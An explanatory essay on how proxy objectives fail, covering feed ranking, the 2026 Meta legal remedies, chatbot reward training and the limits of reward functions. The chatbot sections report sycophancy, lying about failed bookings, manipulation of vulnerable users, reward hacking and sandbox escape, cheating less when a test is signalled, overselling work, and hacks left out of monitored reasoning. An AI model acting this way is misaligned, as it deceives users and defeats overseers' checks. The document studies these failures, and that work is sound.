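A quality score rates a post regardless of who will see it. Paid raters can assign the score, or a model can learn to imitate them. Google, for instance, employs raters who judge search results using detailed guidelines. Quality scores work best against faults that people can describe in advance, such as clickbait.

Facebook tested its scores by removing many of them from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy or tabloid-like. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

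Improving a feed for its users can sometimes help the company too. Workshop participants generally believed that many kinds of quality score increase retention. They had seen far more tests than the public has, but companies have more reason to keep and remember the scores that helped.

To use a quality score, someone still has to decide what counts as quality, and people disagree. A score based on surface features is also easy to game. For example, a publisher who learns which insults lower a post's score can express the same contempt politely.

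Bridging scores avoid some of this by measuring agreement between groups that usually disagree. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans like one post, while 35% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans like another. With equal numbers in each party, both posts average 32.5% approval. A simple bridging score could take the lower of the two parties' figures, which would give the first post 5 and the second 30.

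A 2020 Facebook study found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality. Twitter's Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts, favours notes that people on both sides of a dispute find helpful. Moehring and colleagues say that platforms have otherwise made only limited use of bridging. The experiment by Stray and colleagues described earlier, which included bridging feeds, found a small reduction in polarisation.

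Agreement is a proxy too. A pleasant but uninformative post may get a higher bridging score than an accurate report that embarrasses one party. Someone also has to choose which groups' agreement counts. And a score that requires wide approval would hide the niche items in Besbes and colleagues' model, which a few people love and most people don't want.

### Waiting a year to find out

A two-week test would have missed the reversals at Facebook and YouTube. To detect them, a company needs a holdout group, a random set of users whose feed stays the same while everyone else's changes. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for about four and a half years, says in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept a change that hurts their current numbers but might help in two years.

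*Better Feeds* would make such tests compulsory. Moehring and colleagues recommend that platforms start a new holdout group every year, keep it for at least twelve months, and publish how many users in each group stayed, what they said in surveys, and how the groups compared on measures of harm. They want outside auditors because a company could cheat by ceasing to retrain the models that serve the holdout group, which would make that group's feed worse and the new feed seem better than it was.

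A long test would detect the harm that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, in which sessions grow longer until users quit. It would miss users who regret every visit but keep coming back, unless the surveys revealed their regret. Like a short test, it would also miss most changes in what publishers produce. A comparison after a year covers hundreds of changes to the feed, so it may not show which one caused the harm.

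Changing how a feed ranks posts hardly affects broad measures of people's lives. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its change to "meaningful social interactions", it found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new ranking and a group kept on the old one for six months. Across platforms, ranking changes typically shift measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. The effects may be small, or they may build up slowly or be concentrated in a few people and hidden by the average. Either way, engineers would learn very little from an objective based directly on well-being.

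*Better Feeds* also recommends that platforms disclose the data their ranking uses, roughly how heavily each signal counts, and the measures they use to judge the teams responsible. It recommends that they offer at least one feed designed for "long-term user value", meaning outcomes that match what people want when they think ahead. This feed should be the default for minors, and a platform that doesn't know what serves minors in the long term should give them a feed that isn't personalised.

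Moehring and colleagues don't think everyone should go back to chronological feeds, which reward frequent posting. In the 2020 election experiment described earlier, Facebook's chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70%. But their proposal leaves each platform to decide how to measure long-term value, which is the hardest part of the problem. A company could choose daily use as its measure and carry on much as before, though the disclosures would let outsiders see that it had done so.

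### Revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete proxies assumes that the proxy never changes, which gives designers a reason to keep updating theirs. Another reason is that the meaning of a signal can change. Milli, Belli and Hardt give the example of videos on Twitter. Watching one presumably became weaker evidence of interest once videos began to play automatically. Rerunning their method on new data can correct for this, provided that the anchor's meaning has not changed.

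Companies also revise weights by hand, as Facebook did for political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also rank political and health posts differently. These revisions came after staff found a problem. A platform that measures only engagement may never find such a problem, so revising the proxy depends on other evidence, such as surveys or holdout groups, that the company doesn't optimise for as hard. Each revision also gives publishers something new to adapt to.

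### Limiting the feed instead

Two legal cases against Meta in 2026 led to a different kind of remedy, which restricts what the feed can do to young people but mostly leaves its objective unchanged.

The first was in New Mexico. New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes a jury trial on unfair business practices, followed by a trial before a judge on whether Meta had created a public nuisance. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that Judge Bryan Biedscheid found Meta had intentionally used features including endless scrolling and content recommendations to keep users, especially teenagers, on its platforms longer. He also found that these features had contributed to depression, self-harm and other problems among young people. On 6 August, he ordered Meta to pay $567 million, of which $420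 million is for treatment. The jury had already imposed penalties of $375 million.

Meta must also change some of its products. A five-year decree includes restrictions on notifications and on adults' contact with minors, according to *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*, a Reuters report published by KSL. In *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, an Associated Press report, Huamani and Schuettler (2026) also describe a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. The measures cover only children in New Mexico and have no deadline, and Meta says it will appeal.

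The court order against Meta does not change how the feed ranks posts. The blog post *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (rawveg, 2026) quotes paragraph 173 of the order, which grants "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". The judge counted recommendations among the causes of the harm but left their objective to the company. A fixed payment for past harm doesn't change the ranking either, though it might affect the objective indirectly if Meta expected to pay more in future for every extra hour that teenagers spend on its apps.

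The second case ended in a settlement with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) announced the settlement on 26 August, and a judge had approved it by the next day. Meta will pay about $18 billion over ten years, though $5.3 billion of this depends on what YouTube and TikTok do. The company presents the agreement as building on its existing efforts to support teenagers, not as an admission of wrongdoing.

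Most of the terms will last ten years. By default, people under 18 in the participating states and territories get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, and can't use the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. They need a parent's permission to turn off the daily limit. Direct messages are exempt from both restrictions. Teenagers will also get a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use.

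None of the terms Meta lists changes what its personalised feed optimises. The closest is a new option that lets teenagers make a non-personalised feed their default, and parents can require them to do so. *Better Feeds* recommends giving minors such a feed by default, and the difference is likely to matter. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid the like counts on their posts when they had to choose to do so, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Meta will remind teenagers about the new feed, which may help a little.

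The main advantage of limits over a better objective is that nobody has to measure what a post is worth. A night block protects some sleep whether the feed ranks by clicks, surveys or anything else. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, it sets a minimum for something valuable that the proxy leaves out. A prompt every 15 minutes gives the reflective self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model a chance to leave before the next item tempts the impulsive self.

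But limits protect only what someone has thought to specify, and the ranking rule can still put the teaser above the investigation within the two hours. A teenager who normally spends an hour a day on the apps would never reach the limit, and the company would still gain if that hour became two.

Limits on one company's apps may also send people to other apps. Meta says this happens with teenagers, which is plausible, though the argument serves Meta's interest in having its competitors face the same rules. The states will receive the last $5.3 billion in full only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and each make a matching payment.

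## The same gap in chatbots trained on ratings and tests

A feed chooses among a few hundred candidate posts that people have already written, but a chatbot writes its own answers, so its training searches through everything the model could say. Companies train chatbots largely on two kinds of score: predictions of what people will approve of, and automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

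### How ratings become a training objective

Training on human preferences takes several steps:

1. A company starts with a language model that has learned to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text.
2. It trains the model on good answers, written by people or by other models, so that the model answers questions instead of merely continuing them.
3. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. The company collects many thousands of these choices.
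4. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts the choices.
5. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Step 4 uses the logistic formula from click prediction, with the difference between two scores in place of the weighted sum:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

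If 60% of people prefer answer A, its score should be 0.41 higher than B's.

In step 5, companies usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, because the reward model has learned only from answers like the ones people compared. Wang and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

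Here π is the chatbot, r(x, y) is the score of answer y to question x, and π_ref is the model from step 2. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

This objective can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the chatbot at first gives a flattering answer 20% of the time and a frank one otherwise. If 60% of raters prefer the flattering answer, the odds in its favour are 1.5 to 1, and maximising the objective multiplies the chatbot's odds of flattering by 1.5 to the power 1/β. The chatbot then flatters 27% of the time if β is 1, and 94% of the time if β is 0.1.

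### What a rater can't check

Ratings have one clear advantage over clicks, since people rate an answer after reading it and can mark it down if they notice it is misleading.

People often don't notice when a reply is wrong. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may immediately approve of a confident, reassuring reply and discover much later, or never, that it was mistaken. Wang and colleagues point out that a flawed evaluator can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

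Raters also respond to qualities that often accompany a good answer, such as length, politeness, neat formatting and agreement with the user. A careful answer may well be long, so a reward model can learn to give higher scores to longer answers. But writing more is easier for a chatbot than reasoning better, and training will favour whichever raises the score.

Some companies replace the human raters with another language model, which is much cheaper. The chatbot then learns to give answers that this model rates highly, even where those ratings differ from human judgement.

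### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

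OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of fresher data and of memory, which carries information about a user between conversations.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

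Changes that look harmless when tested separately can cause a problem together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a new signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the new signal has 20% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second new signal with the same scores also gets 20%, the main signal's weight falls to 60% and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

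OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of abilities and behaviour | Generally good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |

The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called that the wrong decision.

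The trial was a weak safeguard because it used some of the same evidence as the training. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, it raises both the training score and the trial result. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but their errors were more likely to differ from those in the user feedback.

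After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and trials looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and let some users volunteer for an earlier test phase.

OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help when users tire of flattery or discover that the advice was bad. It would help less when a user stays happily convinced that a weak business plan is brilliant. OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change contributed, so the thumbs data may have mattered less than popular retellings suggest.

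### A few users who reward manipulation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested a stronger version of this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained small open models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on feedback from users simulated by another language model. The four settings were therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice about risky actions and questions about politics.

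The chatbots reliably learned harmful ways to earn good ratings. In the booking setting, the chatbot learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage some users' harmful habits, including drug use.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users vulnerable to manipulation. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from what they wrote and to manipulate them, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Training reinforces this behaviour because the chatbot gains approval from the 2% without losing any from the rest. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user, and the answers would look fine on average.

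Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety training and using another model to filter out bad answers before the chatbot learned from them. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation sometimes became subtler. The filter is another proxy, so training can favour manipulation that the filter misses.

The users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to respond well to manipulation, so the experiment can't show how often real people reward it. But the result for the 2% requires only that a few people do, and that their messages contain enough clues to tell them apart from other users.

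### Measuring the turning point

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known measurements of overoptimisation in language models in 2022. Human raters would have been far too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable internal settings) and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices and used them as proxies.

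The researchers then optimised against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. They measured distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The true score followed simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. In both formulas, the true score rises at first and later falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. When the system picks the best of n answers, d² is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it is easy to work out where the peak lies. With invented values of 1 for a and 0.2 for b, the results are:

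| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 1.20 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first hundred answers, and the decline after the peak is slow, so a company that stopped a little too late would lose very little here. It could lose much more if it kept going.

Reward models that were larger or trained on more comparisons allowed more optimisation before the true score fell. Increasing the Kullback–Leibler penalty did not measurably improve the true score at a given distance, so its effect resembled stopping early. All these results use a large reward model in place of people, so they leave out any error it shares with the small ones.

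Work from 2025 and 2026 has added more to the list of possible failures than to these curves. Wang and colleagues sort the failures by what the chatbot exploits. In the mildest, it exploits surface features such as length. In others, it invents reasoning that leads to an acceptable answer, or exploits the particular weaknesses of an automated judge. In the most serious, it changes the test itself, which became possible once models could edit files and run programs. Wang and colleagues also suggest that retraining the evaluator alongside the chatbot can leave both with the same blind spots, in which case revising a proxy may help less than designers expect. This is a hypothesis, and the four kinds of failure fit the evidence whether or not it is true.

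### Predicting whether someone will come back

Chatbot companies also measure engagement. Meta tests new versions of an assistant by giving them to random groups of users and comparing engagement after seven days. It has more versions than it can test this way, so Li, Nath and colleagues built a forecast for choosing which ones to try (*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, 2026).

A classifier trained on past conversations predicts whether a user will return and start a new session within six hours. Each new version of the chatbot answers the same 4,832 test cases, and the classifier scores its answers. A formula combines the difference in scores between the new and current versions with three other features, including whether the new version's underlying model is in a higher or lower capability tier than the current one's.

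The researchers fixed the formula and then compared its forecasts with 113 results from eight later experiments:

| | Full formula | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|
| Firm predictions | 75 | 72 |
| Correct | 58 | 24 |
| Wrong direction | 0 | 31 |
| No clear change in the experiment | 17 | 17 |

In an earlier batch, the classifier got the direction wrong in all 22 comparisons between models from different tiers. It was trained on conversations with existing assistants, and the patterns that accompanied return visits in those conversations were evidently a poor guide to assistants with different abilities. Adding the tier corrected this. However, the full formula was not clearly better than the classifier alone at comparing versions from the same tier, which is the comparison Meta's teams most often need.

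Even a perfect forecast would predict only engagement. Li and colleagues state that "the optimization target is not user welfare" and that a system tuned towards that target can reward needlessly long interactions. For example, someone who gets a clear answer about how to descale a kettle has no reason to return that day. If the answer doesn't work, they may return within the hour, which is scored as the better result under the six-hour label.

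According to the paper, Meta doesn't train the assistant directly on the forecast, and people review the results before a launch. But Meta uses the forecast to help choose which stages of a model's training and which sets of standing instructions to test live. This favours versions that bring people back, as repeated product tests can for feeds. The live test won't correct for this because it also measures engagement.

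### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Approval matters much less when a program can check the chatbot's answer. The program can compare a mathematical result with a known solution or run code on a set of tests. Researchers call training on these checks reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and flattery is useless in it because praise doesn't affect whether an answer passes.

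Tests cover only a sample of what the software should do, so they are a less complete check than the reference transcript used in speech recognition, which contains every word the program should write.

Suppose a model has to write a function that identifies leap years. The tests check that 2023 is not a leap year and that 2024 and 2028 are. Three quite different programs pass:

- One applies the full rule, under which a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.
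- One accepts every year divisible by 4, so it gets 1900 and 2100 wrong.
- One accepts only 2024 and 2028, the leap years in the tests.

All three programs get full marks, so the reward doesn't favour the first. Testing 1900 would expose the second. The third could pass any number of new tests if the model can read them and copy the answers, so developers keep some tests hidden. Even excellent tests may not check whether the code is secure or another programmer can understand it.

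A model that works as an agent, running commands and editing files, may have still more ways to pass, such as changing the tests or finding the stored answers. Developers call such shortcuts reward hacking, or cheating. In July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) recounts the episode.

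### How often it happens now

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes two ways the AI testing organisation looked for reward hacking by OpenAI's o3. On tasks with no maximum score, staff inspected runs with suspiciously high scores. Where they found cheating, they read every run of that task and found many more attempts, most of which had failed and so did not show up in the scores. On tasks with a maximum score of 1, a high score was not suspicious in itself, so they had another model look for suspicious behaviour. Both methods produced many false alarms.

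The problem was still widespread in mid-2026. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most did not admit it when asked.

By December, models had come to differ greatly. The safety company Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios that offered a shortcut. In one, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was using. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%, according to InternetUA. Training on checkable results therefore doesn't lead to a fixed amount of reward hacking, at least in the kinds of scenario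 Gray Swan tried.

But a low measured rate of cheating is also a proxy. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes a quick and tentative experiment with a task that gives models an opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. If a model behaves better when it sees signs of a test, the test will underestimate how often it cheats in ordinary work.

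Experiments on smaller models also show that models with a similar ability to cheat can differ in how often they do so without being told to. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training two open models on examples of exploits in coding tests and then trying them on 13 new kinds of exploit. When told to look for exploits, both found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, one still used exploits in about 25% of cases and the other in fewer than 5%.

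When no program can easily check a model's work, the person receiving it is in the same position as the rater, able to see only whether it looks good. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, written in April 2026, describes models that oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. According to the post, this happens mostly on large or difficult tasks, especially those outside ordinary software engineering.

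### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. They could also penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. Google estimated the possible effects of this by analysing an existing training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had also reached the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, so anyone who monitored only those words would have concluded that the penalty was working.

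Meanwhile, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the increase in unmentioned hacks.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell from 89 to 80. The penalty therefore did little to reduce the hacks that the model mentioned, and it made the reasoning a much worse way to find hacks.

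## What an objective function can and cannot encode

Designers can replace a failing objective with a better one, but three obstacles may remain. The objective may take a form that can't express the task, the system may have no record of what matters, and people may disagree about how much of one good to give up for another.

### What a sum of rewards can express

Much of reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what has to be true of someone's preferences for this to hold. They begin with four conditions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

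- Given any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- If someone ranks a banana between an apple and chocolate, there is some gamble between the apple and the chocolate that they like exactly as much as the banana.

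If a person's preferences meet all four conditions, we can give every outcome a score so that the person always prefers the option with the higher average score. An outcome can be a whole history of events, so the preferences can be complex. The reward for each step is then how much that step changes the score of the history so far.

Computing this reward can require remembering everything that has happened. Engineers usually choose a Markov reward instead, which depends only on the current situation and action. Efficient algorithms exist for Markov rewards, but *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markov reward can express certain tasks.

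One of their counterexamples has only two situations and two actions, and the task is to take each action in exactly one of the situations. Suppose a news site leads with either sport or politics each morning and each evening, and the editor wants each topic to lead once a day. The reward depends only on the time of day and the topic, so it consists of four numbers: m₁ and m₂ for sport and politics in the morning, and e₁ and e₂ for the same topics in the evening.

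| Morning | Evening | Reward for the day | What the editor wants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | Politics | m₁ + e₂ | Yes |
| Politics | Sport | m₂ + e₁ | Yes |
| Sport | Sport | m₁ + e₁ | No |
| Politics | Politics | m₂ + e₂ | No |

The two good plans together score m₁ + m₂ + e₁ + e₂, and so do the two bad ones. If each good plan scores 10, the bad plans also total 20, so at least one of them scores 10 or more. Therefore, no choice of numbers makes both good plans score higher than both bad ones.

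Rewarding a single plan is easy. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out, the designer can give +1 for every action that follows the plan and −1 for every other action. But to do this, the designer must already know what the system should do in every situation.

Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient method that finds a suitable reward for a known environment or shows that none exists. They tried it on randomly chosen tasks in small environments, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward. Such tasks were more common when the acceptable behaviours differed more from one another.

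Bowling and colleagues reply that the counterexample breaks a fifth condition. They prove that a Markov reward can express a set of preferences exactly when those preferences meet this condition and the other four. Under the fifth condition, putting the same experience before two futures may weaken someone's preference between them by some factor, but must not reverse it. The editor's preferences break this condition because the editor prefers politics in the evening after a morning of sport, but sport in the evening after a morning of politics.

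The site can solve the problem by remembering the morning's topic and giving a reward when the evening's topic is different. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a general tool called a reward machine, which keeps just enough memory to make the reward Markov again, so ordinary learning algorithms can handle the task. In the paper's mining example, the machine gives a reward of 1 if the agent has previously collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum.

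Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found that the same restriction affects some very common goals. One is caution. Designers may prefer a system that reliably earns 5 points to one that has an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. They might try to rewrite the reward so that large totals count for less. But if the new Markov reward ranks every conceivable history in the same order as the old one, its totals can differ from the old totals only by a constant factor and a constant amount. The gamble therefore still wins. (The proof assumes that a reward loses no more than half its weight with each step of delay.)

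Designers may want a system to keep its options open, as in the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start". An ordinary reward depends on what happens, whereas this instruction concerns what could happen. In a known environment, designers can list the places from which return is possible and penalise all the others. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward expresses such an instruction in every environment.

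Their test is strict because the reward must rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one. They argue that this is appropriate because learning systems rarely find the best policy. They also note that specialised algorithms can handle many of these goals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists several ways of stating goals that can express more than a Markov reward, including constraints, strict priorities and temporal logic (a formal language for statements about the order of events).

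For a feed, this is probably the easiest of the three obstacles to overcome. A sum of separate rewards for each post can't express a preference for variety, for example, but the platform can adjust the rewards based on what else is on the page.

### What behaviour leaves open

An objective gives the same score to any two events that leave the same record. No formula based on clicks alone can distinguish a satisfied reader from one who feels cheated, no matter how many clicks a site collects. Survey answers might reveal the difference.

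Designers might still hope to work out what people value from the whole pattern of their behaviour. This is the aim of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain what someone does. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare it with similar methods in economics. Both fields assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from some variation that looks random from outside. With two options, A and B, the usual formula is the one that reward models use, with one extra number, σ:

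$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_A-v_B)/\sigma}}$$

Here v is the value of an option, and σ is a positive number that measures how random the choices look. Suppose a reader who can open either gossip or politics opens gossip 73% of the time. If σ is 1, gossip is worth 1 unit more to the reader than politics. If σ is 2, it is worth 2 units more, but this changes only the scale. But if σ could be −1, the reader would tend to choose the worse option, and the same clicks would imply that gossip is worth 1 unit less than politics.

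The clicks can't tell us whether σ is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this. Compare two explanations of someone who always opens gossip:

1. The reader wants gossip and picks what they want.
2. The reader wants to avoid gossip and picks the opposite of what they want.

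Different explanations of what a person wants can predict the same clicks on every page. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward plus a "planner", the process that turns the reward into behaviour. They show that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. So even someone who knew exactly what a person would do in every situation could not rule out any reward without making assumptions about the planner.

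Choosing the simplest explanation does little to rule out the second one, absurd as it sounds, because it is the first with two minus signs added and so is hardly more complicated. A third possibility, that the reader wants nothing and just behaves this way, is among the simplest of all.

The explanation most people would accept is probably much longer, because it has to describe human errors in detail. For example, seeing an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full explanation would have to include the size of that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the acceptable explanation is longer, but they do not prove it. Their measure of simplicity depends on the programming language used to write the explanations, although they expect the result to hold in any reasonable language.

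They conclude that a machine needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or how they err that observation alone can't provide. People seem to share many of these. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example of someone who is red in the face and shouting insults. We assume that this person is angry and that this is not a good thing.

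Behaviour can still reveal a lot about preferences when the assumptions linking the two are reasonable. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps used a model with 360 million parameters to infer travellers' preferences from 110 million trips, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. It is fairly safe to assume that most people choose a route because they like it, but the same assumption is less safe for people who keep scrolling late at night.

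A system that infers people's goals from their behaviour can reach a definite but wrong answer if its assumptions about that behaviour are wrong. Russell points out that a machine watching a chess game might conclude that the loser wanted to lose if it assumed that people never make mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that its own method still produces a definite reward when its model of behaviour is wrong, though not necessarily the person's real one. Researchers are trying to assume less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), for instance, allows for people whose behaviour changes as they learn.

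Giving a system information about what people value doesn't help if its objective leaves those values out. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that picks one video a day for each user from 1,000 candidates. Users are more likely to finish a video if it suits their preferences, but also if it uses tricks that work on them, such as cliffhangers. One version had complete information about each user and maximised the chance that they would finish the video. Users finished about 77% of its videos and were on average 2.4 points worse off than if they had done something else. Another version always chose the video that best suited the user's preferences. Users finished only 46% of those, but were about 3 points better off.

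The researchers made the tricks as effective as real preferences, so these figures don't measure how much harm an actual feed does. But both versions had information about what users valued, and only one version's objective rewarded using it.

### Exchange rates between goods

Most designers care about several things. Skalse and Abate prove that if a Markov reward can express a trade-off between several rewards, a weighted sum of those rewards can express it too. The weights determine how much of one good is worth giving up for a given amount of another. Facebook's points for likes and comments worked this way.

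Bowling and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose its reward loses 1 point for each minute of delay and a million points for each death. The taxi would then save a minute whenever doing so adds less than a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. Designers who find this too risky can raise the penalty for a death, but the taxi would still trade some safety for time. With an unlimited penalty, it would never set out, since every trip involves some risk.

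Data can help find the rates at which people trade time for safety, for example by measuring how far drivers go out of their way to avoid a dangerous road. But passengers may disagree with one another, and a cyclist on the taxi's route has no say in how fast it drives. The company still has to decide whose rate to use and how much each person's safety should count, which are normative decisions in Hadfield-Menell's sense.

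Skalse and Abate compare their result to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, under which a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences if certain conditions hold. That theorem doesn't determine the weights either.

We may be unable to rank some goods against each other. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of virtues such as justice and mercy, where this inability differs from indifference. If someone is indifferent between an apple and a banana, a slightly better apple should settle the matter, but a judge torn between justice and mercy may stay torn even if one option improves a little. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a reward function can't represent goods like these, and that designers should be aware of what they give up when they write one.

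Designers can sometimes set a limit instead of an exchange rate. For example, a news site might maximise clicks as long as complaints average no more than one a day. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints of this kind can violate the coin-toss condition. Suppose page A gets 10 clicks and 1 complaint a day, while page B gets 50 clicks and 2 complaints. The site has to choose A. But suppose that on half of all days it shows a third page that gets 10 clicks and no complaints. It can then show B on the other days, because complaints average 1 a day. The site now prefers B to A, because B gives an average of 30 clicks a day and A would give 10.

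A single reward therefore can't express this rule in general, though specialised algorithms can follow it. Somebody still has to decide how many complaints are acceptable.

### Six questions about an objective

Designers can look for these problems before they build anything, by asking six questions about the objective they have in mind:

1. **What does the system record?** The objective can't respond to anything else.
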